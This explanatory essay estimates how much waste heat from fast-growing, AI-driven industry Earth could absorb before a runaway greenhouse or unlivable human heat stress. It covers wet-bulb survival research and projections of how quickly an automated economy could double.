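Balbi and Lingam trace the waste-heat argument to the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who published a calculation in 1961 and repeated the conclusion in 1969. He wrote that, at the growth rate of the time, human heat production would be "comparable with the energy coming from the sun" in less than two hundred years. World energy use would have to grow about 5 percent a year, close to the pace of the 1960s, to rise from that decade's roughly 6 TW to 122 PW, the solar power Earth absorbs, in two centuries. Growth has since slowed.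 *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the average from 1964 to 2024 at 2.1 percent a year.

In 1972 Budyko also worked out that warming is proportional to the ratio of waste heat to sunlight. Balbi and Lingam's formula reduces to the same relation when Q is small. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner extended the idea to other planets, suggesting that if every technological society heats its planet, growth in energy use might limit how long any such planet stays habitable.

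The table can be used to check Eric Chaisson's 2008 projection that waste heat would warm Earth by about 10 K in 350 years if energy trends continued. Growth of 2 percent a year would multiply energy use about 1,000-fold in that time, from about 16 TW to 17 PW. Without feedbacks, 17 PW gives about 10 K of warming, so Chaisson's figure seems to leave out the feedbacks, which would have a very large effect at that level of energy use.

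Mark Flanner ran a full climate model in 2009 with the waste heat he expected by 2100. Balbi and Lingam compare his results for the continental United States and western Europe with their own formula, using a waste heat of 1.2 W/m². The formula gives 0.36 K of warming, and Flanner's simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. Balbi and Lingam consider this good agreement, but it is a weak test of the formula for the whole planet because winds carry heat out of a warm region into its cooler surroundings. If every part of the world released 1.2 W/m², there would be no cooler surroundings, and the standard sensitivity implies almost 1 K of warming.

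Balbi and Lingam report that climate-model studies up to 2019, including Flanner's, project as much as 1 K of global warming from waste heat over the next century if energy use keeps growing at its current rate. That looks high, because a century of 2 percent growth brings waste heat to 0.3 W/m², which adds about a quarter of a degree at the standard climate sensitivity. The 1 K figure probably reflects faster growth or warming in particular regions. By any of these estimates, waste heat is a minor concern for the rest of this century at ordinary growth rates.

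### The most a humid planet can radiate

A planet's temperature is normally kept in check because a warmer surface radiates more heat, but water vapour can stop this from working. As the oceans warm, they put more vapour into the air, until the lower atmosphere becomes opaque to nearly all the infrared radiation that carries heat away. Then only the upper layers of moist air can radiate directly to space.

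The temperature of those layers hardly depends on the surface temperature. Goldblatt and colleagues found that the level where the heat escapes stays between 250 and 300 K even as the surface warms by hundreds of degrees. Further warming adds vapour at the bottom of the atmosphere but barely changes the top, so the outgoing heat stops rising, at about 282 W/m² in their calculation.

If a planet takes in more energy than it can radiate, it keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated, a process called a *runaway greenhouse*. The surface reaches a new balance only at about 1,400 to 1,600 K, when it is hot enough to radiate at shorter wavelengths that pass through water vapour. The British meteorologist George Simpson found this limit on outgoing radiation in a 1927 calculation and thought it was a paradox.

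Waste heat adds directly to what the planet has to radiate, so enough of it will reach the ceiling. Extra carbon dioxide warms the surface, but once the planet's temperature stabilizes, it still absorbs and radiates about 240 W/m². Goldblatt and Watson therefore conclude that carbon dioxide alone is very unlikely to cause a runaway, although they do not rule it out, because hot, steamy atmospheres are poorly understood. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) also concludes, from simulations, that no plausible amount of greenhouse gas from human activity would set off a full runaway.

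Astronomers apply the same reasoning to planets heated by tides. A planet on a stretched orbit close to its star flexes, and the friction warms its interior. Kane and Miles (2026), in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, add this heat to the absorbed starlight and compare the total with the ceiling, because the planet has to radiate both. They cite a 2013 calculation by Rory Barnes and colleagues for an Earth-mass planet orbiting a small star at the hot edge of the habitable zone. In that calculation, 1 to 10 PW of tidal heat was enough to trigger the loss of the planet's water over about 100 million years. Such a planet starts closer to the ceiling than Earth does, so the figure does not apply directly to Earth, but it shows that petawatts are the right scale.

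Balbi and Lingam's formula can also be very misleading at high temperatures, because it lets Earth radiate more heat than the ceiling allows. They use 330 K as a typical temperature for a *moist greenhouse*, a hot but stable climate in which so much vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that the planet slowly loses its water to space. Their formula reaches 330 K only when waste heat is about 172 W/m², or 88 PW. Earth would then be radiating 410 W/m², far above the limit for a humid atmosphere.

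### How much room is left

The simplest estimate of the margin is the ceiling minus the 240 W/m² that Earth now absorbs. Goldblatt and Watson used a ceiling of 285 W/m², which leaves 45 W/m², or 23 PW. Other published ceilings range from 276 to 310 W/m², which gives margins of 18 to 36 PW. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) attributes the lower ceiling to work by Franck Selsis and colleagues, and the higher one is the top of the range that Kane and Miles report.

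This subtraction is too simple because it assumes that Earth would keep reflecting 30 percent of its sunlight as it warmed, but water vapour also absorbs sunlight. Goldblatt and colleagues calculate that a cloudless atmosphere of pure steam would absorb 294 W/m² of today's sunlight, more than the 282 W/m² it could radiate. An Earth whose oceans had already evaporated would therefore stay that way, even with no waste heat. The researchers infer that the present climate is stable because much of the air is dry and clouds reflect more heat than they trap.

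Goldblatt and colleagues estimated the margin for a planet like today's by modelling a single column of partly dry air above a surface brightened to stand in for low clouds. At moderate temperatures the column could radiate more heat than it absorbed, because the air was not yet mostly water vapour. The peak surplus is the extra heat the climate can take before a runaway greenhouse begins. It was 24 W/m², or 12 PW, with pre-industrial levels of greenhouse gases, 18 W/m² with the levels expected in 2100 under a high-emissions scenario, and 8 W/m² under extreme emissions. At 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly seventy times today's level, there was no surplus. Greenhouse gases may not cause a runaway on their own, but they reduce the waste heat needed to start one.

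A single-column model cannot represent winds or real clouds. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) gradually increased the sunlight in a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere. Average sunlight today is 341 W/m², and the modeled climate stayed stable up to about 375 W/m². Earth would absorb about 70 percent of the extra 34 W/m², or 24 W/m², which is 12 PW over the whole planet. If a warmer, ice-free Earth reflected only 20 percent of sunlight, the figure would be 14 PW.

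In this model, air that rises near the equator loses its water as rain and sinks over the subtropics as dry air, which lets more heat escape. Parts of these dry belts emit more than 282 W/m². Clouds have the opposite effect, because they form higher up as the planet warms and trap more heat than they reflect. When Leconte and colleagues left out the changes in clouds and ice, the runaway began only above 400 W/m² of sunlight. Uncertainty about clouds can therefore shift the estimated limit on energy use by many petawatts.

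Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, also found that a runaway set in at 375 W/m² of sunlight with carbon dioxide near present levels, and at 400 W/m² without carbon dioxide. Their model was developed from the one Leconte and colleagues used, so the agreement between the two results is not independent confirmation. They raised the sunlight in steps and were not trying to find the exact threshold.

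A different family of models gives a higher limit. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, compare the 375 W/m² result with earlier simulations by Eric Wolf and Brian Toon, in which Earth stayed stable with 21 percent more sunlight than today. That much extra sunlight would add about 50 W/m² of absorbed heat, or 25 PW. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's new simulations, with carbon dioxide held constant, the average surface temperature passes 323 K (50 °C) about 1.7 billion years from now, when the Sun should be about 17 percent brighter. Earth would then absorb roughly 40 W/m² more than today, equivalent to about 21 PW of waste heat. They also found that older, simpler models generally exaggerated the warming from a brighter Sun.

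| Basis for the estimate | Room left | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 285 W/m² minus today's 240 | 45 W/m² | 23 PW |
| Single-column model, pre-industrial greenhouse gases | 24 W/m² | 12 PW |
| Same model, high emissions in 2100 | 18 W/m² | 9 PW |
| Same model, extreme emissions | 8 W/m² | 4 PW |
| Three-dimensional model, runaway above 375 W/m² of sunlight | 24 W/m² | 12 PW |
| Three-dimensional model, stable at 21 percent more sunlight | at least 50 W/m² | at least 25 PW |

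A fair summary of the margin is 10 to 20 PW for an atmosphere like today's, though it could be 25 PW or more if the more stable models are right. The uncertainty is about as large as the margin. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds from snowball to moist or runaway* (2018) cites a threshold of 1,430 W/m² of direct sunlight for an Earth-like atmosphere, give or take 10 percent. That 10 percent, averaged over the globe and after subtracting what Earth reflects, is 25 W/m², or 13 PW.

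No one has tested these models against a real planet at such temperatures. About 50 million years ago, in the Eocene, Earth was some 10 K warmer than now, with perhaps a few thousand parts per million of carbon dioxide, and it did not lose its oceans. As Goldblatt and colleagues point out, this is reassuring about greenhouse gases. But it provides little evidence about waste heat, because the Eocene Earth radiated only about as much energy as Earth does now.

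All these simulations add heat by brightening the Sun rather than by heating the ground directly. A watt adds the same amount to the planet's total either way, but sunlight falls mostly on the tropics, whereas industry could cluster anywhere. Clouds and winds might respond differently to waste heat, and these simulations do not test whether they would.

The warming table breaks down at the margin of 24 W/m² of added heat. The standard sensitivity gives 19 K of warming and a stable climate there, but Leconte and colleagues find no stable climate beyond that point. In their model, the sensitivity must therefore rise before the limit, and 12 K of warming could take well under 7.7 PW. The simulations by Haqq-Misra and Wolf support the table, with a sensitivity close to 0.8 K per W/m² up to about 35 K of warming. At 22 PW, the figure for 12 K without feedbacks, Earth may well be past the limit.

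If Earth crossed the limit and took in 10 W/m² more than it could radiate, the oceans would take some twenty thousand years to evaporate. The excess would be about 5 PW, and evaporating all the oceans requires around 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules. People would face lethal heat near the beginning of that period. Turning off the machines early would let Earth cool, but there may be a point after which it no longer would. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) suggests that a runaway is hard to reverse once it has begun, partly because cloud behaviour changes.

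### The Kelvin limit

Nachtrieb and Smith offer a much more generous limit in their paper on AI and energy growth. They define the *Kelvin limit* as the point at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to 373 K, or 100 °C. They express the distance to it as a coefficient, k, and divide k by the growth rate to get the number of years left:

k = ln[(P/D) × ((373/T₀)⁴ − 1)]

P is the sunlight Earth absorbs, D is today's energy demand, T₀ is the starting temperature, and ln is the natural logarithm. Their inputs are 5.474 million exajoules (EJ, a billion billion joules) of incoming sunlight a year, an albedo of 0.30 and a demand of 633 EJ a year, so P/D is about 6,050. They report a k of 10.0.

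This value requires a starting temperature, T₀, of about 255 K, which makes (373/T₀)⁴ − 1 equal to 3.58 and k equal to 9.98. With the actual average surface temperature of 288 K, the expression equals 1.81 and k is 9.30.

The lower temperature comes from their balance equation, which has no greenhouse effect. A body that radiates 240 W/m² straight to space has a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C, which fairly describes Earth seen from space. But 373 K is meant to be the temperature of the ground, so the starting temperature should be that of the ground too. Setting T₀ to 288 K lowers the limit from about 434 PW to 220 PW, so the mistake overstates the limit by a factor of two, or one doubling of energy use.

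The corrected estimate still has a more serious error, because a humid atmosphere can radiate only about 300 W/m² to space. A surface at 373 K would have to send out about 670 W/m² with today's greenhouse effect, or about 1,100 W/m² with none. Earth would therefore enter a runaway greenhouse long before waste heat reached 220 PW, and its surface would warm far beyond 373 K.

Water boils at 100 °C (373 K) under today's air pressure, but that temperature has no special importance for a planet with oceans. Goldblatt and Watson explain that vapour from a hot ocean would add its weight to the atmosphere, which would raise the boiling point. At 373 K the surface pressure would be about double today's. Some liquid ocean would remain until the surface reached 647 K, above which liquid water and vapour are no longer distinct.

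For a margin of 10 to 20 PW, the published Kelvin limit is about 20 to 45 times too high, and the coefficient should be between 6.2 and 6.9 instead of 10.0. At the 15 percent growth rate in Nachtrieb and Smith's AI scenario, this difference of four to five and a half doublings would shorten their 67-year estimate by more than twenty years.

The paper's central argument still holds, because exponential growth reaches any fixed limit quickly and a lower limit sooner. Even the corrected figure is too high a limit for people. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, calls the 67 years an upper bound because Earth would be uninhabitable for humans well before its surface reached 373 K. If 6 to 12 K of warming would make it uninhabitable, the limit is about 4 to 8 PW with feedbacks, between one and two percent of the published Kelvin limit.

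## How much warming would make Earth unliveable for people?

After roughly 5 to 8 K of warming, the worst heat of the year would be dangerous even for healthy young adults in most places where people now live. At 11 or 12 K, it could kill them within a day if they had no cooling. Harvests and ecosystems might fail with less warming. But unless there were a runaway greenhouse effect, heat alone probably would not kill everyone, because mountains and polar regions would stay cooler and people can cool buildings.

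### Why the body fails

A resting person produces about 100 W of heat and has to lose it to the surroundings. Blood carries the heat from the body's core, at about 37 °C, to the skin, which normally stays at 35 °C or below. When the air is hotter than the skin, only evaporating sweat cools the body.

*Wet-bulb temperature* is the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool a surface to. A thermometer wrapped in wet cloth measures it. The cloth cools far below the air temperature in dry air but not at all in saturated air. Once the wet-bulb temperature reaches skin temperature, sweat and wind can no longer remove heat from the body. If a 70 kg body retained all of the 100 W of heat it produces, its temperature would rise about 1.5 K an hour.

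Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, put the limit of survival at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, give or take a degree or two. In their weather data, the wet-bulb temperature never passed 31 °C anywhere, and the yearly peak in most places was 26 to 27 °C. Deserts are hotter than the tropics but drier, so their wet-bulb peaks are no higher. Wet-bulb temperatures probably go no higher because very warm, humid air rises and sets off storms that cool the ground.

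In one climate model, peak wet-bulb temperatures rose 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming. They began to exceed 35 °C in small areas at about 7 °C of warming, and at 11 to 12 °C they did so where most people live today. The 35 °C limit assumes a naked person resting in the shade, soaked with water, in gale-force wind, so real people would be in danger with less warming.

### What happened to volunteers

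Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, tested the 35 °C limit in a climate chamber in Pennsylvania. Their volunteers swallowed a capsule that transmits core temperature, wore T-shirts and shorts, and pedalled very gently to imitate daily activity. Every five minutes the researchers made the chamber slightly hotter or more humid, until core temperature began to climb. For every volunteer, this happened below a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. It happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6 °C in humid air at 36 to 40 °C, and at 26 to 28 °C in hotter, drier air.

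*Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024) gives several reasons for the gap. The volunteers' skin warmed to between 36 and 38.5 °C, which left little or no temperature difference to carry heat out of the body's core. People can sweat only so much, and clothes slow evaporation. The volunteers were also used to a mild climate, so people in the tropics might tolerate more heat. The chamber had no strong sun, which would lower the limit, and little wind, which would raise it.

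A rising core temperature does not kill immediately. *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (Meade, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) first found this turning point for each of 12 volunteers, at about 32.3 °C. The same people then stayed in the chamber for up to nine hours slightly above it and, in another session, slightly below it. At 33.7 °C, core temperature rose steadily, and the researchers projected heat stroke within ten hours. At 30.9 °C it also rose, but so slowly that heat stroke would take about 35 hours, as Grist reported. The turning point therefore separates heat that can kill within a day from heat that must last into a second day to kill. In real heatwaves, the wet-bulb temperature usually drops 2 to 3 °C at night, which gives some relief.

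Two newer experiments tested the 35 °C level directly. In *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) had healthy young adults do light office work in the heat. At wet-bulb temperatures of 32 and 33 °C, the sessions lasted the full eight hours. At 34 and 35 °C, some ended in less than three hours because the researchers stopped them when core temperature reached 39 °C or the strain became severe.

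At the same wet-bulb temperature, hotter, drier air is more dangerous than cooler, more humid air. Cheng, McCahon and colleagues, in *Human physiology at the upper limit of extreme heat exposure*, had young adults exercise in the heat for a week to acclimatise, then sit in three combinations of heat and humidity, each with a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Compared with the most humid air, at 38 °C, the projected time to heat stroke was about three hours shorter at 46 °C and four hours shorter at 54 °C.

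Age lowers the limit further. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates a survival limit of 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older adults, with the lowest values in dry heat. ANU's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* describes six recent heatwaves with peaks between 24 and 31 °C. All six passed the modelled survival limit for older people in direct sun, and five were each associated with at least a thousand deaths.

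Death records fit these limits only loosely. *Reclassifying lethal heat*, by Rouse, Debnath and colleagues, examined 125,411 hot spells in 140 cities and found recorded heat deaths in 979 of the spells. More than half of these deadly spells stayed below a wet-bulb temperature of 25 °C, while 1,343 spells passed 30 °C without a recorded death. Some deaths surely went unrecorded, and the researchers say their data for India are incomplete. They accept that an absolute limit exists, but think many people die because the heat is unusual for them. So an afternoon above 31 °C will not kill most of a city's people, though it may kill many who are old or sick.

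### From wet-bulb limits to global warming

Sherwood and Huber's ratio of 0.75 gives a rough conversion. The table starts from a typical yearly peak of 26.5 °C.

| Wet-bulb limit | What it means | Global warming at which a typical place reaches it once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30.6 °C | Core temperature starts to climb (Vecellio and colleagues, humid air) | 5.5 K |
| 32.3 °C | Core temperature starts to climb (Meade and colleagues) | 7.7 K |
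| 35 °C | No heat loss even in ideal conditions (Sherwood and Huber) | 11.3 K |

With climate feedbacks, these levels correspond to about 3.5, 5 and 7 PW of waste heat. They are measured from the climate of 1999 to 2008, so they are about half a degree closer to today's climate. The ratio comes from simulations of carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet, but waste heat from factories near cities could warm inhabited places more than the average.

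Lowering the limit from 35 to 30.6 °C reduces the warming needed to reach each threshold by about 6 K, so the first small areas should pass the limit after about 1 K of warming instead of 7 K. That agrees with separate climate projections by Vecellio and colleagues, who used the lower limits. They found that many people in South and East Asia, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa would face heat beyond these limits at 1.5 to 2 K above pre-industrial temperatures. Such heat would spread to the Americas at 3 K and Australia at 4 K.

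### Work, crops and ecosystems

Outdoor work becomes dangerous before rest does, because working muscles produce heat. Hess, Hite and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of the Recommended Alert Limit Curves for Occupational Heat Exposure*, tested safety guidance for people doing steady manual labour, whose bodies produce around 450 W. The guidance uses an index that combines temperature, humidity and sunshine. It allows people to work the whole hour at 24.1 °C on this index, half of each hour at 28.4 °C and a quarter at 29.7 °C. A rise of 5.6 °C on the index therefore cuts permitted working time by three-quarters, and farming in much of the world still depends on manual labour.

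Heat also reduces crop yields directly. Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each degree of global warming cuts yields by 7.4 percent for maize, 6 percent for wheat and about 3 percent for rice and soybeans, without adaptation or the fertilising effect of carbon dioxide, which waste heat does not provide. If losses grew linearly, 6 K of warming would cut maize yields by 44 percent and wheat yields by 36 percent. The real losses could be larger, since a few hours near 40 °C at flowering can leave maize and rice sterile, or smaller if farmers moved north or changed crops. About a third of the world's crop calories now feed animals, so people could survive a large loss if they ate the grain themselves and shared it.

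*Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change* (Strona and Bradshaw, 2018) gives the most alarming estimate for ecosystems. Strona and Bradshaw simulated 2,000 Earths with invented species linked in food webs, then heated or cooled them until everything died. In one version, a species died only when the temperature left its tolerable range. In the other, it could also die from losing its food, which made the loss of diversity up to ten times greater. With both causes of death included, 5 to 6 K of warming was enough to eliminate most life in the simulations.

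This result depends heavily on how easily the invented species can change their diet, adapt or move. Real ecosystems have flourished in hotter climates. Sherwood and Huber note that mammals lived through a period perhaps 10 K warmer than now, when the yearly wet-bulb peak was probably 32 to 33 °C in most places. Many were much smaller than their later relatives, which would have helped them shed heat. But those ecosystems had many thousands of years to adjust, and during an industrial explosion ecosystems might have only decades. Six kelvins is a reasonable warning level for ecosystems, though it is much less certain than the limits of the human body.

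### Regions, most people, everyone

"Unliveable" can mean that people lose some regions, that most people die, or that humanity dies out. Losing some regions would take the least warming. At 3 or 4 K of warming, parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf could become places where nobody can safely spend a summer day outdoors, although people with air conditioning might well stay. *Intensifying global heat threatens livability for younger and older adults* (Parsons, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) finds that some places already have hours when no physical activity is safe.

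Warming would kill most people only if the food system collapsed or lethal heat reached most homes faster than people could move or build shelters. Somewhere between 6 and 12 K of warming seems enough to cause this, and its speed would matter as much as its size. Billions of people might migrate if the warming took two centuries, but if it took ten years, they would be trying to enter cooler countries whose own harvests were failing.

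Human extinction would require much more warming. In Sherwood and Huber's simulation of about 10 K of warming, peak wet-bulb temperatures in Siberia exceed anything in today's tropics but mostly stay below 35 °C. Humid air also cools by roughly 4 or 5 K per kilometre of height, so a plateau at 4,000 metres would be about 16 to 20 K cooler than the coast. A small population could live outdoors there when the lowlands were deadly, if it could grow food and nobody else took the land. The threshold for extinction by heat alone is therefore close to the runaway limit of 10 to 20 PW.

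### Cooled shelters

*Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* warns that a single wet-bulb threshold can overstate the danger, because people already live in places that would kill them without technology. Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning would save most of humanity. They thought that billions could not afford it, that it would confine people to their homes, that it would not protect wild animals or outdoor workers, and that every power failure would threaten lives.

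Sheltering everyone would take a small share of the energy in a world with petawatts of power. If each of 8 billion people needed 1 kW for cooling, the total would be 8 TW. A person eats about 100 W of food energy, so an indoor farm that turned 2 percent of its electricity into food would use 5 kW per person. That adds 40 TW for 8 billion people, twice today's world energy use. The combined 48 TW is about 1 percent of the energy use that would make the shelters necessary, and its heat would warm Earth by less than 0.1 K.

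Cooling makes the outdoors hotter because an air conditioner releases the heat it removes plus the heat from its own electricity. Most of the removed heat had leaked in from outside, so over the long run the electricity is the main addition. The local effect can still be substantial in a dense city. Salamanca and colleagues estimated in 2014 that air conditioning raised night temperatures by more than 1 °C in parts of Phoenix, Arizona. Cooling also takes more electricity as the outdoors warms. If the outdoor temperature rises from 35 to 47 °C, an ideal cooling machine needs nearly five times as much electricity to keep a room at 25 °C, because the room takes in a little more than twice as much heat and removing each unit of heat takes a little more than twice as much work.

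The harder problem is who would control the shelters. A shelter needs compressors, fans, pumps, refrigerant and electronics, and few towns could make all of these. If AI-run industry supplied the parts and the power, the residents would live only as long as those directing the industry kept supplying them. Whether those in charge would want to is a separate question. The residents could not strike or leave, and in the conditions of Meade's hotter session a power cut could kill them within a day. Cellars would offer some protection outside the tropics, since the ground ten metres down stays near the yearly average temperature. In a city that now averages 10 °C, the ground at that depth would probably remain below 30 °C even after 12 K of global warming. People could survive a power cut in such a cellar, but they would still need a supply of food.

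### When machines would feel the heat

Many silicon chips can run at 85 °C or more. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, the human core is only about 2 K warmer than the coolest surface that evaporation can provide, while a chip at 85 °C is 50 K warmer and sheds heat easily. Many of today's data centres tolerate less heat than their chips do, because they cool servers with air at no more than about 27 °C. Liquid cooling largely removes this limit. Aquasar, a computer that IBM and ETH Zurich built in 2010, kept its chips below 85 °C with water at about 60 °C. A cooling tower can bring water to within about 5 K of the wet-bulb temperature, so such a machine could run until the wet-bulb temperature reached 55 °C, 20 K above the limit for people.

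Other equipment tolerates heat less well. Engineers commonly design power transformers for air no hotter than 40 °C, and their insulation ages about twice as fast for every 6 or 7 K rise in temperature. Lithium-ion batteries also wear out quickly when hot. These parts would need larger radiators, lighter loads or a new design.

Hotter surroundings would reduce industrial efficiency only modestly. For a power station with steam at 550 °C, raising the cooling water from 30 to 42 °C lowers the maximum possible efficiency from 63 to 62 percent. A data centre that chilled its water to 20 °C in air 12 K hotter would need extra power equal to 4 percent of its heat output with an ideal chiller, or perhaps 8 percent with a real one. At 12 K of warming, most people could not safely go outdoors on the worst days, while industry would lose less than a tenth of its output to extra cooling.

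Machines can tolerate much higher temperatures than people, but only slightly more growth in energy use. An extra 20 K of wet-bulb temperature corresponds to about 27 K of global warming, by which point the climate would probably have become unstable. People reach their limits at about 3.5 to 7 PW, and the runaway begins at 10 to 20 PW, or 0.5 to 2.5 doublings later. If industry doubled every two years, that growth would take one to five years, though the oceans would delay the warming for both people and machines.

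The advantage also depends on robots doing the repairs. As long as human crews maintain the power lines and factories, heat that stops the crews also stops the industry. Even an industry without human workers would benefit from cooler surroundings, so the high plateaus and polar coasts where people could still live outdoors would also be the cheapest places to cool a data centre.

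## How soon could AI-driven industry reach that scale, and would fuel or metals run out first?

At its historical growth rate, world energy use would take about 250 years to reach 4 PW, enough to warm Earth by some 6 K. A fully automated economy might reach that level in under 20 years if it could copy its own factories as fast as recent estimates suggest. At that pace, heat would probably become deadly before fuel ran out. Shortages of copper and nickel might slow the expansion earlier, unless industry could use much less of them.

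### Energy use now

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks energy supply and demand for governments. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), as much as two dozen data centres the size of Meta's in Louisiana would use. Electricity use in data centres built for AI rose 50 percent.

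The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). This is an average of 3.3 TW, of which data centres took 1.7 percent. Their share of primary energy is below 1 percent, even counting the energy lost in power stations.

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of about 14 percent a year. Shortages are a bigger obstacle to faster growth than money. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expects them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. Efficiency gains have not reduced demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people have taken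 up video generation and software agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

Outside data centres, growth is much slower. World electricity use rose 3 percent in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Total energy demand therefore grew about 1.3 percent, a pace at which it would double in a little over 50 years. Waste heat would reach petawatts this century only if energy demand grew much faster than it does now.

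### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how AI might expand industry. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double the output of a typical worker, that better management would triple the output of a typical firm, and that people leaving office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The gain would come only once, because people can only work so efficiently.

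Robots would then replace the human workers. No single robot would have to copy itself, as long as the factories together could make everything they needed, including more robots and factories. Output could then grow without more people. Eventually the machines might shrink to microscopic size, since small things can usually copy themselves faster than large ones.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, a doubling would take about a year. They reached this figure in two ways:

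- **From factories.** Each year, US manufacturing produces value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and machines, so it could replace them in about two years. Round-the-clock operation and better management could cut this to a year or less.
- **From robots.** A $100,000 robot that did the work of six $40,000 labourers would earn back its price in five months. The need to build new factories quickly raises this to one or two years, and free AI design work brings it down to about a year.

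They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take about five and a half years.

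Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed at which industry could eventually grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which suggests that complex things can copy themselves that quickly. But a rat's food already contains the molecules it needs, whereas a factory has to start from ore. Forethought published the analysis as a rough research note, and it is best read as a reason to take fast growth seriously rather than as a forecast.

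### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives more detailed estimates. Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Together with companion data on buildings and equipment, the tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of each.

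To illustrate the method, suppose an economy makes only machines. It produces 100 a year, uses up 40 of them as inputs and needs 10 to replace worn-out ones, which leaves 50 for expansion. If producing 100 machines a year takes a stock of 90, the growth rate is 50/90, or 0.56 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or 1.2 years.

For many products the equation has the same form:

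(I − A − D)x = λKx

x lists the output of each industry. A holds the inputs used up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment needed. I is the identity matrix, which stands for output itself. The largest possible λ is the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together. John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s, and Binder solves the equation for 398 US industries.

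His main estimate assumes that factories run day and night, with pauses for maintenance. The table adds one complication at a time.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers do the work, at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes 1 month to enter use, buildings 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
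| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows much more slowly because it has a limited number of workers. A new factory is of little use without people to run it, so most output goes to consumption, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. If factories could also produce their own workers, it would be worth reinvesting far more of their output.

Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it can work around the clock. His figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain comes from an estimate that is uncertain by four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before accounting for delays and consumption. In a comment posted as djbinder, he accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth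 considerably, though he expects costs to fall quickly.

The energy supply matters more. An economy that ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would double every 1.5 years, again not counting delays and consumption. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours is far too little for reliable solar power. More storage would slow growth further, unless factories could shut down at night.

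These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to start at full speed. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models a transition in which consumption never falls. If half of output goes to investment and new capacity takes six months to build, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them now.

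### Faster methods

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how factories could change their methods without any new technology. They could remove offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need, and average plants could move closer to the best ones. They could also replace durable machines with cheap ones that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years would spend nearly all its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. Some old methods would become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery. That is an advantage when labour is almost free. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

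Construction delays limit how much such improvements can speed up growth. If capital could grow at a rate k without delay, but new capital takes τ years to enter use, the actual growth rate λ satisfies λ = k × e^(−λτ). With k at 2 a year and a six-month delay, λ is 1.13 a year, and the doubling time rises from four months to seven. Doubling the machines' productivity then raises the growth rate by about half.

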